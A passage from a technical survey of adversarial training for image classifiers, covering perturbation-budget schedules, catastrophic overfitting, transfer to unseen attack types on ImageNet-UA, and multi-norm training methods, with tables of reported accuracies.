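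Their remedy is oracle-aligned adversarial training, where the oracle again stands for the label a person would give. Collecting human labels during training would be too expensive, so the method constructs attacks that should either preserve or change the label. It works as follows for a final budget of 16/255:

1. Train at 4/255 for the first quarter of the epochs (passes through the training data), then raise the budget in a straight line to reach 16/255 in the last epoch.
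2. Until the budget reaches 12/255, train much as in TRADES with AWP, because the changes are still hard to see.
3. From 12/255 onwards, alternate between steps 4 and 5.
4. Run a gradient attack out to a reference budget of 16/255 or more, where the image may have begun to resemble another class. Call this perturbation δ̂, and cut it back to the current budget to get δ. Train the network's answer on x + δ towards the blend α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x + δ̂), with α falling from 1 to 0.8.
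5. Search for a perturbation that maximises L(x + δ, y) − λ · LPIPS(x, x + δ), with λ rising from 0 to 1, and train the network to give the same answer as on the clean image.

Subtracting LPIPS, a network-based perceptual distance, in step 5 steers the attack away from changes that would alter what the image shows. Addepalli and colleagues found that LPIPS could separate label-preserving attacks from label-changing ones when computed with an adversarially trained network, but not with an ordinary one, so they compute it with an averaged copy of the network in training. Step 4 substitutes the network's prediction at the larger budget for a person's judgement, which is reasonable only if a robust network classifies heavily altered images roughly as a person would.

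The resulting model had 80.2% clean accuracy, and its accuracy under GAMA was 51.4% at 8/255 and 22.7% at 16/255. TRADES with AWP, trained at 8/255, had almost the same clean accuracy and scored 50.1% and 19.7% under GAMA. On WideResNet-34-10, a larger network, the first method beat TRADES with AWP under AutoAttack by 58.0% to 56.2% at 8/255 and by 26.6% to 23.1% at 16/255. On ResNet-18, PGD training at 16/255 was more accurate against attacks at 16/255, but its clean accuracy was 15 points lower.

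Addepalli and colleagues give more weight to Square Attack than to GAMA at 16/255, because Square Attack's random search usually leaves the object recognisable. Under Square Attack, oracle-aligned training scored 31.2%, compared with 28.5% for TRADES with AWP.

Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that the labels explain only part of the gain in clean accuracy. Removing both the blended answers and LPIPS but keeping the rising budget gave 77.2% clean accuracy. Also fixing the budget at 16/255 throughout gave 71.6%. The rising budget therefore accounts for 5.5 of the 8.6 points that the full method gained over the fixed-budget version, and the two label-related parts for the other 3.1. Those two parts also lowered accuracy at 16/255, by 2.2 points under GAMA and 0.9 under Square Attack. Some of this seems to be real robustness lost in exchange for clean accuracy. The GAMA drop could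 be harmless if the network was rightly changing its answer on images that had changed class, but the original label should usually still hold under Square Attack, and repeated training runs varied by only about 0.14 points.

### Raising the budget during training

Other methods also start with weak attacks. One reason, which Addepalli and colleagues take from earlier work, is that the loss stops improving very early if training uses large perturbations from the start. They compared three such methods, each with a final budget of 16/255:

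- **Extended adversarial training** trains at 8/255 and then switches to 16/255 for only five epochs. With PGD, it reached 72.0% clean accuracy and 23.0% under GAMA at 16/255.
- **Friendly adversarial training** stops each attack once it has fooled the network a set number of times, and raises that number as training proceeds. It reached 75.3% and 22.9%.
- **Adversarial training with early stopping** ends each attack once the wrong label leads by a set margin, and raises the margin over time. It reached 66.8% and 26.5%.

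PGD training at 16/255 throughout gave 64.9% clean accuracy and 26.7% robust accuracy at 16/255, so these methods mostly traded robustness at that size for clean accuracy. The version of Addepalli and colleagues' method with only the rising budget beat extended and friendly training on both measures, with 77.2% and 24.9%. However, it also used AWP, so the schedule may not explain all of the improvement.

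Increasing the perturbation budget during training does not always help. In tests of *FrameShield* (2025), a system that detects unusual events in video, it gave no significant improvement over a fixed budget. The usable budgets were much smaller than on CIFAR-10. Training at 1/255 or 2/255 was unstable and gave poor results even on clean video, so the system uses 0.5/255.

### Sudden collapse at large budgets

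A different failure, called catastrophic overfitting, mainly affects the faster kind of adversarial training, which replaces the many PGD steps with a single FGSM step. Within a few epochs, accuracy under PGD can fall to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply, sometimes above clean accuracy. Clean accuracy may not fall, so anyone who tests only with clean images and FGSM will think that training is going well.

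Teymourian and colleagues connect the collapse to the fixed size of the training perturbations. An FGSM step of fixed length always lands at the same distance from the image, so the network can reduce its training loss by becoming accurate at that distance while still making errors at smaller distances, where PGD finds them. They call this "epsilon overfitting".

One collapsed CIFAR-10 model, trained with FGSM at 8/255, had an accuracy of 38.2% under FGSM at 3/255, 91.3% at 5/255 and 58.1% at 9/255. Under PGD, its accuracy was below 0.2% at all three sizes. True robust accuracy cannot rise as the perturbation size grows, so FGSM must be missing adversarial examples at 5/255.

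Larger budgets make the collapse more likely. Teymourian and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models at four budgets with several one-step methods. Each cell of the table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under ten-step PGD at the training budget.

| One-step method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 90.6 / 61.5 | 87.3 / 41.9 | 86.9 / 12.1 | 83.9 / 8.9 |
| MultiGrad | 87.6 / 66.5 | 80.6 / 43.3 | 73.5 / 36.7 | 74.9 / 0.0 |
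| N-FGSM | 87.4 / 66.4 | 79.1 / 48.7 | 69.4 / 37.5 | 61.2 / 29.2 |
| SORA | 87.9 / 66.9 | 79.9 / 48.6 | 72.2 / 37.3 | 67.7 / 27.1 |

MultiGrad was competitive at 12/255 but had no robustness at 16/255. ATAS, which sets its step size from the size of the gradients, was already failing at 12/255, with a spread of almost ten points between runs. A one-step method that works at the usual budget may therefore fail completely at twice that budget.

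N-FGSM avoids the collapse here by adding strong random noise before the FGSM step. SORA, Teymourian and colleagues' own method, varies the length of the step instead. It compares the gradient before the step with the gradient at the attacked image. If the loss rises in a nearly straight line, the two gradients agree and a long step is safe. If they disagree, the surface is curved and a long step may jump over the worst point. The longest step allowed is

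α = min(2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v))

where v is a running measure of agreement that equals 1 when the gradient has not changed, in which case α is 2ε. Each colour value then gets its own random step between 0 and α, so that the network doesn't see one fixed perturbation size. Training computes both gradients anyway, and the method adds almost no cost.

On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, SORA's clean accuracy was 6.5 points higher than N-FGSM's, but its robust accuracy was 2.1 points lower. On PathMNIST, a collection of small images of bowel tissue, SORA scored 35.5% under AutoAttack and N-FGSM 1.9%, with training and testing at 8/255. So a perturbation size that is safe on one data set can cause a collapse on another.

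### A method for small budgets

Some defences rely on an approximation that holds only close to the image. Johnson and Rim proposed one in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (August 2026). Many networks consist of units that either pass a signal on or output zero. As long as the same units stay active, such a network is a linear function of its input plus a constant. Johnson and Rim use the pattern of active units to compute a few directions in which the network is especially sensitive, and penalise its response along them. This replaces the inner attack of adversarial training and takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. But a larger perturbation switches more units on or off, so the computed directions describe the network less well.

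The method was tested on MNIST with AutoAttack, with each perturbation's L2 size measured relative to the L2 length of the image. For comparison, a model was trained with 40-step PGD at a relative budget of 0.075.

| Relative L2 budget | Undefended | Johnson and Rim's method | 40-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| 0.02 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 0.075 | 88.4 | 94.9 | 96.6 |
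| 0.10 | 71.5 | 88.5 | 93.7 |
| 0.15 | 17.5 | 60.3 | 76.0 |

Johnson and Rim describe matching PGD training at small budgets as their main result. This is weak evidence, because attacks this small hardly hurt the undefended network either. At 0.02, their model classified only 34 more of the 10,000 test digits correctly than the undefended one. At larger budgets, which are more informative, their method gives substantial protection but falls further behind PGD training as the budget grows. The PGD-trained model kept 76.0% accuracy at twice its training budget, another case of considerable transfer to larger perturbations, though on a much easier task than CIFAR-10.

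### A different budget for each image

A single training budget treats all images alike, although some lie much closer to a decision boundary than others. Several methods therefore fit the perturbation size to the image. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, drop the fixed budget and charge the attack a price for size:

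maximise L(x + δ, y) − λ‖δ‖₂

The penalty λ follows the same schedule for every image. Images that the network classifies correctly and confidently end up with large perturbations, while those it confidently misclassifies get almost none.

They offer a reason why this might help at sizes not seen in training. Let L*(ε) be the highest loss that an attacker can cause with an L2 budget of ε. At the attacker's best choice, a little more budget must raise the loss by exactly what it costs, so

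dL*/dε = λ

A small λ therefore means the worst-case loss rises slowly as the budget grows. Azizmalayeri and Rohban estimated this slope for trained CIFAR-10 models. It averaged 0.38 for their method and 0.86 for PGD training with a fixed L2 budget of 1.3.

Despite the flatter loss, their model's accuracy fell slightly faster than the fixed-budget model's as the perturbations grew. Under L2 PGD at 0.75, 1.00 and 1.25, their model scored 62.4%, 54.2% and 46.5%, and the fixed-budget model scored 59.8%, 51.5% and 45.1%. Their model was more accurate at every size, but it lost 15.9 points over this range while the fixed-budget model lost 14.7. The derivation concerns the loss near the training perturbations, whereas accuracy depends on how many images cross the decision boundary, so a flatter loss need not slow the fall in accuracy.

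Azizmalayeri and Rohban also tested whether varying the budget is enough on its own. In this version, each image's PGD budget was 3%, 30%, 55% or 100% of ε, depending on the probability the network gave the correct label on the clean image. Under 40-step L∞ PGD at 8/255, the model scored 51.5%, compared with 53.4% for a fixed budget. The L2 version was also slightly worse than its fixed-budget counterpart. These results give little sign that individual budgets improve robustness within the norm used for training, although they designed their method mainly for other types of attack.

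Training on the smallest successful perturbation for each image is worse. A model trained on three CIFAR-10 classes with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for this smallest perturbation, lost accuracy faster than the other models tested as the L2 budget grew from 0.1 to 2.

### A network that adjusts to the budget

Hou and Liu's answer to their own grid is to make the budget an input. Their threat-conditional network has one set of shared weights and a small add-on that adjusts the network's internal signals according to ε. If F(x) is the output of a layer, the add-on changes it to

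(1 + Γ(ε)) · F(x) + B(ε)

where Γ and B contain one number for each channel of the layer. A small network computes them from sines and cosines of ε at random frequencies, because using ε directly gave worse results. The add-on increases the number of weights by 4.6%. During training, Hou and Liu draw a budget at random for each attack, with extra weight on zero, and supply the same budget to the network. The trained network scales its signals down slightly as ε grows, which should also weaken the effect of a perturbation.

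The table compares ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20. For the network "given the true budget", Hou and Liu set ε to the attacker's value.

| Model | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, trained at 8/255 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 | 69.8 |
| Ordinary network, random training budgets | 87.6 | 83.8 | 78.6 | 67.0 | 39.2 | 71.2 |
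| Threat-conditional, always given 8/255 | 87.4 | 83.7 | 79.6 | 69.8 | 45.2 | 73.1 |
| Threat-conditional, given the true budget | 93.9 | 87.5 | 80.5 | 66.4 | 45.2 | 74.7 |

The 74.7% average is slightly better than the 74.0% that would come from picking, for each attack, the ordinary model trained at that budget. But a defender doesn't normally know the attacker's budget, or whether there is an attack at all. A wrong setting can greatly reduce accuracy; with ε set to zero, the network scored 11.7% at 8/255. For an unknown attacker, the fairer figure is the 73.1% with ε fixed at 8/255, which lowers clean accuracy from 93.9% to 87.4%. Hou and Liu leave estimating the budget from the input to future work, though any such estimator would give the attacker another component to fool.

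The advantage also shrinks or disappears under AutoAttack. Hou and Liu write that their network matches or beats the best ordinary model at every budget, but their own AutoAttack results contradict this. With the true budget as input, the ResNet-18 version scored 73.9%, 54.7% and 25.3% at 2, 4 and 8/255, while the best ordinary model at each budget scored 75.0%, 57.0% and 31.3%. On WideResNet-28-10, their network scored 24.5% at 8/255 and the best ordinary model scored 37.5%. Averaged over the five test budgets, the threat-conditional WideResNet scored 66.8% under AutoAttack, while an ordinary copy trained at 4/255 scored 69.9% without any information about the attacker.

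## Experiments that train on one attack type and test on others

Mądry and colleagues invited other researchers to attack their adversarially trained MNIST model, on the condition that no pixel changed by more than 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that condition. They used the elastic-net attack, which adds an L1 term to Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack and minimises

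c · h(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

where h is a penalty that falls until the wrong label leads by a chosen margin. The L1 term makes the perturbation sparser. They built the perturbations against three undefended networks and then tried them on the defended one.

With a margin of 30, the attack fooled the defended model on 94.5% of 1,000 digits. The successful perturbations had average sizes of 34 in L1, 4.2 in L2 and 0.97 in L∞. A perturbation that moves all 784 pixels by 0.3 has an L1 size of 235 and an L2 size of 8.4. The successful perturbations were therefore well within the range that training could cover in L1 and L2, and only their largest change to any one pixel was far outside it.

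Retraining with a larger perturbation budget did not help. When Sharma and Chen raised the budget to 0.4, the model scored 11.35% on both clean and attacked digits, the same score it would get by answering "1" every time. Their attack used larger perturbations than Mądry and colleagues' claim covered, but it showed early on that a model can be robust to dense changes and still very vulnerable to sparse ones.

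### Five attack types over a range of sizes

Kang and colleagues ran a much broader test on full-sized photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They trained ResNet-50 networks against L∞, L2, L1, JPEG and elastic attacks, using six or seven sizes of each, then tested every network against all 32 attacks. Each attack targeted one randomly chosen wrong label, so the accuracies would be lower under untargeted attacks.

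Kang and colleagues matched the attacks' size ranges by their effect on models trained against each attack. They also tested deliberately unbalanced ranges, which left out the small sizes of the L1, elastic and JPEG attacks and the large sizes of the L∞ and L2 attacks. With the unbalanced ranges, training against other attack types seemed to give almost no protection against elastic attacks, although over the full ranges it did help against weak elastic attacks.

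Even when the ranges match, the sizes within them may not correspond, because doubling a displacement may strengthen an attack more than doubling an L2 budget does. Kang and colleagues therefore drew only conclusions that would hold however those sizes corresponded.

Training against elastic attacks with displacements of 4 pixels or more generally raised accuracy against elastic attacks of those sizes, but lowered it against all the other attack types. This trade-off does not depend on the choice of scale, because changing the scale cannot turn a loss into a gain.

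The other experiment compares L2 with L∞ training over five pairs of perturbation budgets. The L2-trained networks were slightly less accurate than the L∞-trained ones against L∞ attacks, but more accurate against every other type.

### Overlap between perturbation sets

Geometry accounts for part of the L2 advantage. With colour values from 0 to 1, the five pairs of budgets range from 1/255 in L∞ and 1.2 in L2 to 16/255 and 18.8. Each L2 budget is about 300 times its paired L∞ budget, ε. On a 224 × 224-pixel photograph, an L∞ perturbation of size ε can have an L2 length of up to 388ε, so the L2 budget includes every L∞ perturbation up to 0.77ε. It also includes changes concentrated on a few pixels. The L∞ budget is guaranteed to include L2 perturbations only up to a length of ε, about 1/300 of the paired L2 budget.

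L2 training also covers many L1 perturbations. No value can change by more than 1, so δᵢ² is never larger than |δᵢ|, and

‖δ‖₂² ≤ ‖δ‖₁

An L2 budget of 18.8 includes every perturbation with an L1 size of up to about 354, and four of the seven L1 sizes in the experiment were below that.

Robustness is likely to transfer when the test attack's perturbations fall within the training budget, but this isn't guaranteed, since adversarial training finds only some of the perturbations in that budget. Overlap also doesn't explain every case of transfer. L∞ training helped against weak elastic attacks, even though moving a sharp edge by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, a change far outside any of the L∞ budgets. There is little theory to predict such cases. According to *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to new attacks, knowing that a defence resists one attack gives little idea of which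 others it will resist.

### ImageNet-UA

The ImageNet-UA benchmark tests models against attacks that the defender did not use in training. Its first version, from 2019, added fog, snow and Gabor noise to earlier attack types. The score for each attack is the sum of a model's accuracies at six perturbation sizes, as a percentage of the total for models trained against that attack at those sizes. A score of 100 means that the model does as well overall as the models trained against that attack. The last column below averages the scores for L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor attacks.

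| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | L2 score | Average of six other types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 9.4 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, 18.8 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

An undefended network averaged 14.0 on the six other types, so both kinds of training transferred substantially. But increasing the L∞ budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raised the L∞ score by 6.5 points and lowered the average for the other types by 4.7 points, a drop that a test using only L∞ attacks would have missed.

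In the 2023 revision, Kang and colleagues provide 19 attacks, 18 of them new. As in the earlier snow attack, PGD searches for the most damaging settings of each effect within a limit. The main score, UA2, is a model's average accuracy against eight of the attacks at a medium size. UA2 is not adjusted for what specialised training could achieve, so its values are much lower than the 2019 scores and not comparable with them.

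The table gives the accuracy of three ResNet-50 networks on the full set of ImageNet classes.

| Attack | Effect on the picture | Ordinary training | L∞ training, 8/255 | L2 training, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| JPEG | changes wave coefficients | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 |
| Elastic | warps it | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Wood | overlays concentric rings | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 |
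| Glitch | greys it and shifts colours in horizontal bars | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Kaleidoscope | overlays coloured polygons | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Pixel | makes blocks coarser | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| Snow | adds snowflakes | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Gabor | adds striped noise | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| UA2 | average of the eight attacks | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 |

L∞ training raised UA2 from 1.6% to 10.0% but lowered clean accuracy by more than 21 points. Unrecognisable pictures do not explain the low scores, since human raters chose the right label for 91.2% of the attacked pictures and 95.4% of the clean ones.

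Kang and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline because it reached 13.9%, but its whole advantage in this comparison comes from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the L∞-trained network averages 10.4% and the L2-trained network 10.2%. The JPEG result is probably another case of overlap, since converting pixels into wave coefficients roughly preserves Euclidean length. The 2019 experiments support L2 training better because its advantage there extended to every attack type except L∞.

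How much robustness transfers also depends on the data. On a CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, L∞ training at 8/255 raised UA2 from 7.4% to 39.8%.

A model can score fairly well on UA2 without L∞ robustness. A large ConvNeXt-V2, a modern convolutional network, scored 19.2% on UA2 without adversarial training, but 0.0% under L∞ PGD at 4/255. Its advantage over the ResNet-50 networks comes from a newer design, a larger size and more training data, so it doesn't show that adversarial training is useless. A ConvNeXt-base trained against L∞ attacks at 4/255 scored 22.3% on UA2.

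### Random and natural changes

When the settings of the eight attacks were drawn at random instead of optimised, the adversarially trained networks did worse than the ordinary one. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 55.2%, the L∞-trained one 40.6% and the L2-trained one 43.2%. But the adversarially trained networks were also much less accurate on clean pictures, and the three networks kept 73%, 74% and 77% of their clean accuracy, respectively. Adversarial training therefore did little harm to their tolerance of random changes, but the loss of accuracy on clean pictures carried over to the changed ones. Both adversarially trained networks also did worse than the ordinary one on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with common corruptions such as noise and blur.

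Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, compared L∞ attacks with six random, natural changes: elastic warping, a large dot that hides part of the picture, Gaussian noise, a wave distortion, altered colour saturation and blur. They set the size of each so that it lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by ten points. On five data sets, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the natural changes further, in some cases doubling the loss. Training on natural changes did help against the adversarial ones, and on two of the data sets, one of birds and one of cars, it recovered the full ten points.

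*Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Gulshad and Smeulders, 2021), a follow-up on six data sets, found more mixed results. Adversarial training helped against all six natural changes on STL-10, which has ten broad classes, and against some of them on CIFAR-10. It still hurt on data sets with many similar classes, such as the bird pictures, where it almost tripled the loss from noise and wave distortion.

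Their way of matching sizes limits what these results show. A tiny attack is enough to lower an undefended network's accuracy by ten points. On CIFAR-10, the mean squared change was 0.02 for the adversarial images and 603 for the wave distortion. If both figures are on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the typical adversarial change was about a seventh of one step. The adversarial training used the same tiny budget, so its failure to transfer is weak evidence about a model trained at 8/255. For the same reason, the protection that natural training gave against these faint attacks may not extend to the usual budgets. Kang and colleagues avoid this problem by setting their ranges with adversarially trained models.

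Earlier work conflicts with both directions of the result. According to Gulshad and colleagues, Laugros and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial training had no effect on robustness to natural changes, and that natural training did not protect against attacks. Gulshad and colleagues attribute the difference to having matched perturbation sizes in their own experiments.

### Architecture, pre-training and fine-tuning

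Most of these experiments vary the attack and keep the network the same. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) varies the network instead. It takes 40 networks pretrained on large image collections and fine-tunes them, meaning it continues their training on a smaller data set. All the adversarial fine-tuning uses L∞ perturbations of 4/255. The tests use six data sets and 23 perturbation types: the four AutoAttack methods in each of L∞, L2 and L1, plus 11 common corruptions. The L∞ tests have the same norm and budget as the training, so they don't measure robustness to a new norm.

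The best overall choice was a ConvNeXt-base pretrained on labelled ImageNet pictures, with every weight fine-tuned for 50 epochs using the TRADES loss. Its accuracy averaged 66% over the six data sets and five test conditions (clean pictures, the three norms and the corruptions). On two data sets, one of everyday objects and one of satellite pictures, the best configuration stayed above 80% in all five conditions. This is far better transfer than ResNet-50 showed on ImageNet-UA, but the tests were also closer to the training attack, as none involved optimised snow, polygons or warping.

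Several design choices mattered:

- **Architecture.** Convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbourhoods, won on all six data sets. Among small networks, hybrids that also compare distant parts of the picture did best.
- **Loss.** TRADES beat plain adversarial training overall. The gap grew with network size, and was largest for convolutional and hybrid networks.
- **Pre-training.** Networks that had already undergone adversarial training took the top three places when fine-tuning lasted only five epochs or changed only the last layer. With full fine-tuning, the best of them came ninth.

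The study also recommends switching to a different loss after adversarial pre-training, because five of the six best results from networks pre-trained this way used a different loss. But all of these networks had been pre-trained with plain adversarial training, so switching always meant using TRADES, which was the better loss anyway. The ranking of architectures is also uncertain, because each network received the same total computing budget for tuning, which allowed more settings to be tried on networks that train quickly.

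*A Guide to Robust Generalization* measures how evenly robustness carries over by calculating how strongly the networks' rankings agree across the five conditions. The average correlation was 0.85 for large networks and 0.61 for small ones. A large network that ranks well in one condition will therefore probably rank well in the others, which makes choosing among large networks easier. The correlation doesn't measure how much robustness transfers, because it would be perfect even if every network lost 50 points under a new attack.

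### Weak attacks and chosen types

A model may resist a new attack only because the search for adversarial examples was weak. Under the eight ImageNet-UA attacks, accuracy was 74.1% when the search used 1,000 random tries per picture, but 7.2% when it used gradients.

A gradient search can also fail to find adversarial examples. DINOv2, a large network trained without labels or adversarial examples, had the highest UA2 score, 27.7%. It also seemed to resist L∞ attacks, with 16.7%, 15.3% and 14.4% accuracy under PGD at 2, 4 and 8/255. A robust model's accuracy would normally fall much faster as the budget quadruples. When Kang and colleagues switched to the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack, DINOv2's accuracy fell to 0.0% at all three sizes, whereas an L∞-trained ResNet-50's fell only from 38.9% to 33.8% at 4/255. The ImageNet-UA attacks also rely on PGD, so part of DINOv2's lead on them may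 come from failed searches.

The choice of attacks affects the result even when every search is strong. Removing JPEG from UA2 erases the advantage of L2 training. *Position* notes that ImageNet-UA uses only eight of its attacks, at three strengths, to save computation. An average also assumes that each attack type is equally likely. An attacker who can choose the type would overlay coloured polygons, which leave the L∞-trained ResNet-50 with 0.7% accuracy.

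## Experiments with training for several types or for unseen ones

A defender who expects several attack types can train on all of them. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of doing this. Both run one attack of every type, A₁ to Aₙ, on each training picture, but they use the results differently:

- **The "max" strategy** trains on the attacked picture with the highest loss, maxᵢ L(f(Aᵢ(x)), y).
- **The "avg" strategy** trains on all the attacked pictures and averages their losses, (1/n) · Σᵢ L(f(Aᵢ(x)), y).

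Max training is meant to improve union accuracy, because it prepares the model for an attacker who picks the most damaging type for each picture. Avg training is meant to improve the average accuracy over the types. Both run every attack, so training against three types takes about three times as long as training against one. Tramèr and Boneh point out that combining two finished classifiers, each robust to one type, may produce an ensemble that is robust to neither.

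On CIFAR-10, training their models on L∞ attacks together with either L1 attacks or rotations and shifts raised error by the usual 5 to 10 points compared with training on a single type.

The result on MNIST was much worse. Tramèr and Boneh trained a model with budgets of 0.3 in L∞, 2 in L2 and 10 in L1. It seemed to resist all three types under gradient attacks, but gradient-free attacks cut its accuracy to 52%.

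The cause was gradient masking, which L∞ training on MNIST encourages. The digits are nearly black and white, so a network can resist L∞ changes of 0.3 by, in effect, rounding each pixel to 0 or 1. A slight change to a pixel then has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero. An L1 or L2 attacker can push a few pixels past the halfway point, but a gradient search cannot find which ones to push. The L1 and L2 attacks used in training therefore fail, and the network doesn't learn to resist L1 and L2 changes. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks, which takes a lot of computation, or extending certified defences to several perturbation types.

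### Choosing the norm at every step

Maini, Wong and Kolter proposed multi steepest descent (MSD) in 2020. It replaces the separate attacks with one search, which repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss once.
2. Form three candidate steps from it: its sign for L∞, the gradient divided by its length for L2, and its largest entries for L1.
3. Try all three and keep the one that gives the highest loss.

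Max training runs a separate attack for each of three norms and trains on the worst result, whereas multi steepest descent (MSD) can switch norms partway through a single attack. Training with MSD takes about twice as long as training on one norm, rather than three times as long, because the candidate steps for all three norms use the same gradient. Maini and colleagues reported 47.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the union of the three attack types, compared with 40.6% for earlier approaches.

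### Training only on the extreme norms

Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, propose extreme-norm training, which uses only L1 and L∞ attacks and leaves out L2. Each batch of images gets one of the two attacks, and training uses the norm with the higher recent error more often.

The reason for leaving out L2 is geometric. A ball here is the set of all perturbations within a budget. A linear classifier has a flat decision boundary, so if the boundary misses both the L1 ball and the L∞ ball around a picture, it also misses their convex hull. The hull contains every weighted average of a point in one ball and a point in the other.

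The hull is much larger than the two balls. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 in L1 and 8/255 in L∞, the balls together contain every L2 perturbation only up to a length of 0.22. Their hull contains every L2 perturbation up to about

√(ε₁ · ε∞) = √(12 × 8/255) ≈ 0.61

which is more than the usual L2 budget of 0.5. A linear classifier that resists the L1 and L∞ attacks therefore resists the L2 attack too, without any training on it. Croce and Hein only conjecture that this roughly holds for neural networks, many of which are linear in pieces.

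They tested it by fine-tuning a ResNet-18 already trained against L∞ attacks for three epochs with each method. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Fine-tuning | No attack | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 151 |
| Random norm for each batch | 83.5 | 43.5 | 68.0 | 47.4 | 41.0 | 161 |
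| Avg | 84.2 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 46.9 | 40.6 | 479 |
| Max | 82.2 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 42.2 | 466 |
| MSD | 82.2 | 44.9 | 67.1 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 306 |
| Extreme norms | 82.7 | 44.3 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 42.2 | 160 |

Extreme-norm training reached 68.1% under L2 attacks, about the same as the methods that train on L2. This supports the conjecture, at least at these budgets. The union accuracies of the last three methods differ by less than the variation between runs, so the methods differ mainly in the time they take. MSD's advantage over max training was far smaller here than the gain Maini and colleagues reported, although three epochs of fine-tuning is a different setting from full training.

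Croce and Hein tested with only the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack, which both use gradients. That would be risky on MNIST, but their earlier work had found these two attacks accurate on adversarially trained models. Fine-tuning a much larger network in the same way gave a union accuracy above 51% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a single epoch of fine-tuning produced the first model robust to all three norms.

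### Other budgets and RAMP

The hull argument depends on the budgets, and a comparison in *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of changing them. The comparison includes RAMP (Jiang and Singh, 2024), which trains the network to give similar outputs under attacks in different norms. S2O is a penalty on correlations between a network's weights, which the paper adds to RAMP. All the models are ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, and the L1 budget is 12 throughout.

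| L∞ and L2 budgets | Method | No attack | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 and 0.5 | Extreme norms | 87.2 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| 2/255 and 0.5 | Max | 85.6 | 72.1 | 63.6 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 2/255 and 0.5 | RAMP | 86.3 | 73.3 | 64.9 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| 2/255 and 0.5 | RAMP with S2O | 87.1 | 73.6 | 65.3 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| 8/255 and 1.5 | Extreme norms | 83.5 | 41.0 | 25.5 | 52.9 | 25.5 |
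| 8/255 and 1.5 | Max | 74.6 | 42.9 | 35.7 | 50.3 | 35.6 |
| 8/255 and 1.5 | RAMP | 74.4 | 43.4 | 37.2 | 51.1 | 37.1 |
| 8/255 and 1.5 | RAMP with S2O | 74.9 | 43.4 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 37.5 |

In the lower half of the table, the L2 budget is 1.5, more than twice the 0.61 that the hull covers. Leaving L2 out of training lowered L2 accuracy by ten points compared with max training, though it raised clean accuracy by nine. In the upper half, the hull covers L2 perturbations only up to about 0.31, yet extreme-norm training matched max training under L2 attacks of 0.5. The hull is therefore a rough guide to L2 robustness, and training on the extremes can fail when the intermediate norm has a large budget.

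RAMP's union accuracy was 2.7 points higher than max training's at the first set of budgets and 1.5 points higher at the second. These gains are small compared with the effect of changing the budgets, which shifted every method's union accuracy by more than 20 points.

### Separate experts for separate norms

All these methods make one set of weights serve every norm. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, use a mixture of experts instead, in which a small router network sends each input to one of several specialised parts. They first train one network against L1 attacks and another against L∞ attacks, with weights θ₁ and θ₂, and connect the two by a curve of intermediate networks:

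φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)ω + t²θ₂, with t from 0 to 1

Further training with MSD adjusts ω so that networks along the whole curve have some robustness to all three norms. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, networks near each end did best against that end's norm, while networks in between had the highest L2 accuracy. Zhang and Wang pick the networks on the curve that do best on clean pictures and against each norm. They copy the three layers that matter most under attack from each of these networks, and the router chooses among the copies. All inputs share the rest of the network.

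| Data and budgets (L1, L2, L∞) | MSD, union | ERMC, union | Mixture of experts, union |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (12, 0.5, 8/255) | 15.2 | 15.9 | 18.2 |
| ImageNet-100 (75, 2.0, 4/255) | 35.8 | 37.5 | 39.7 |

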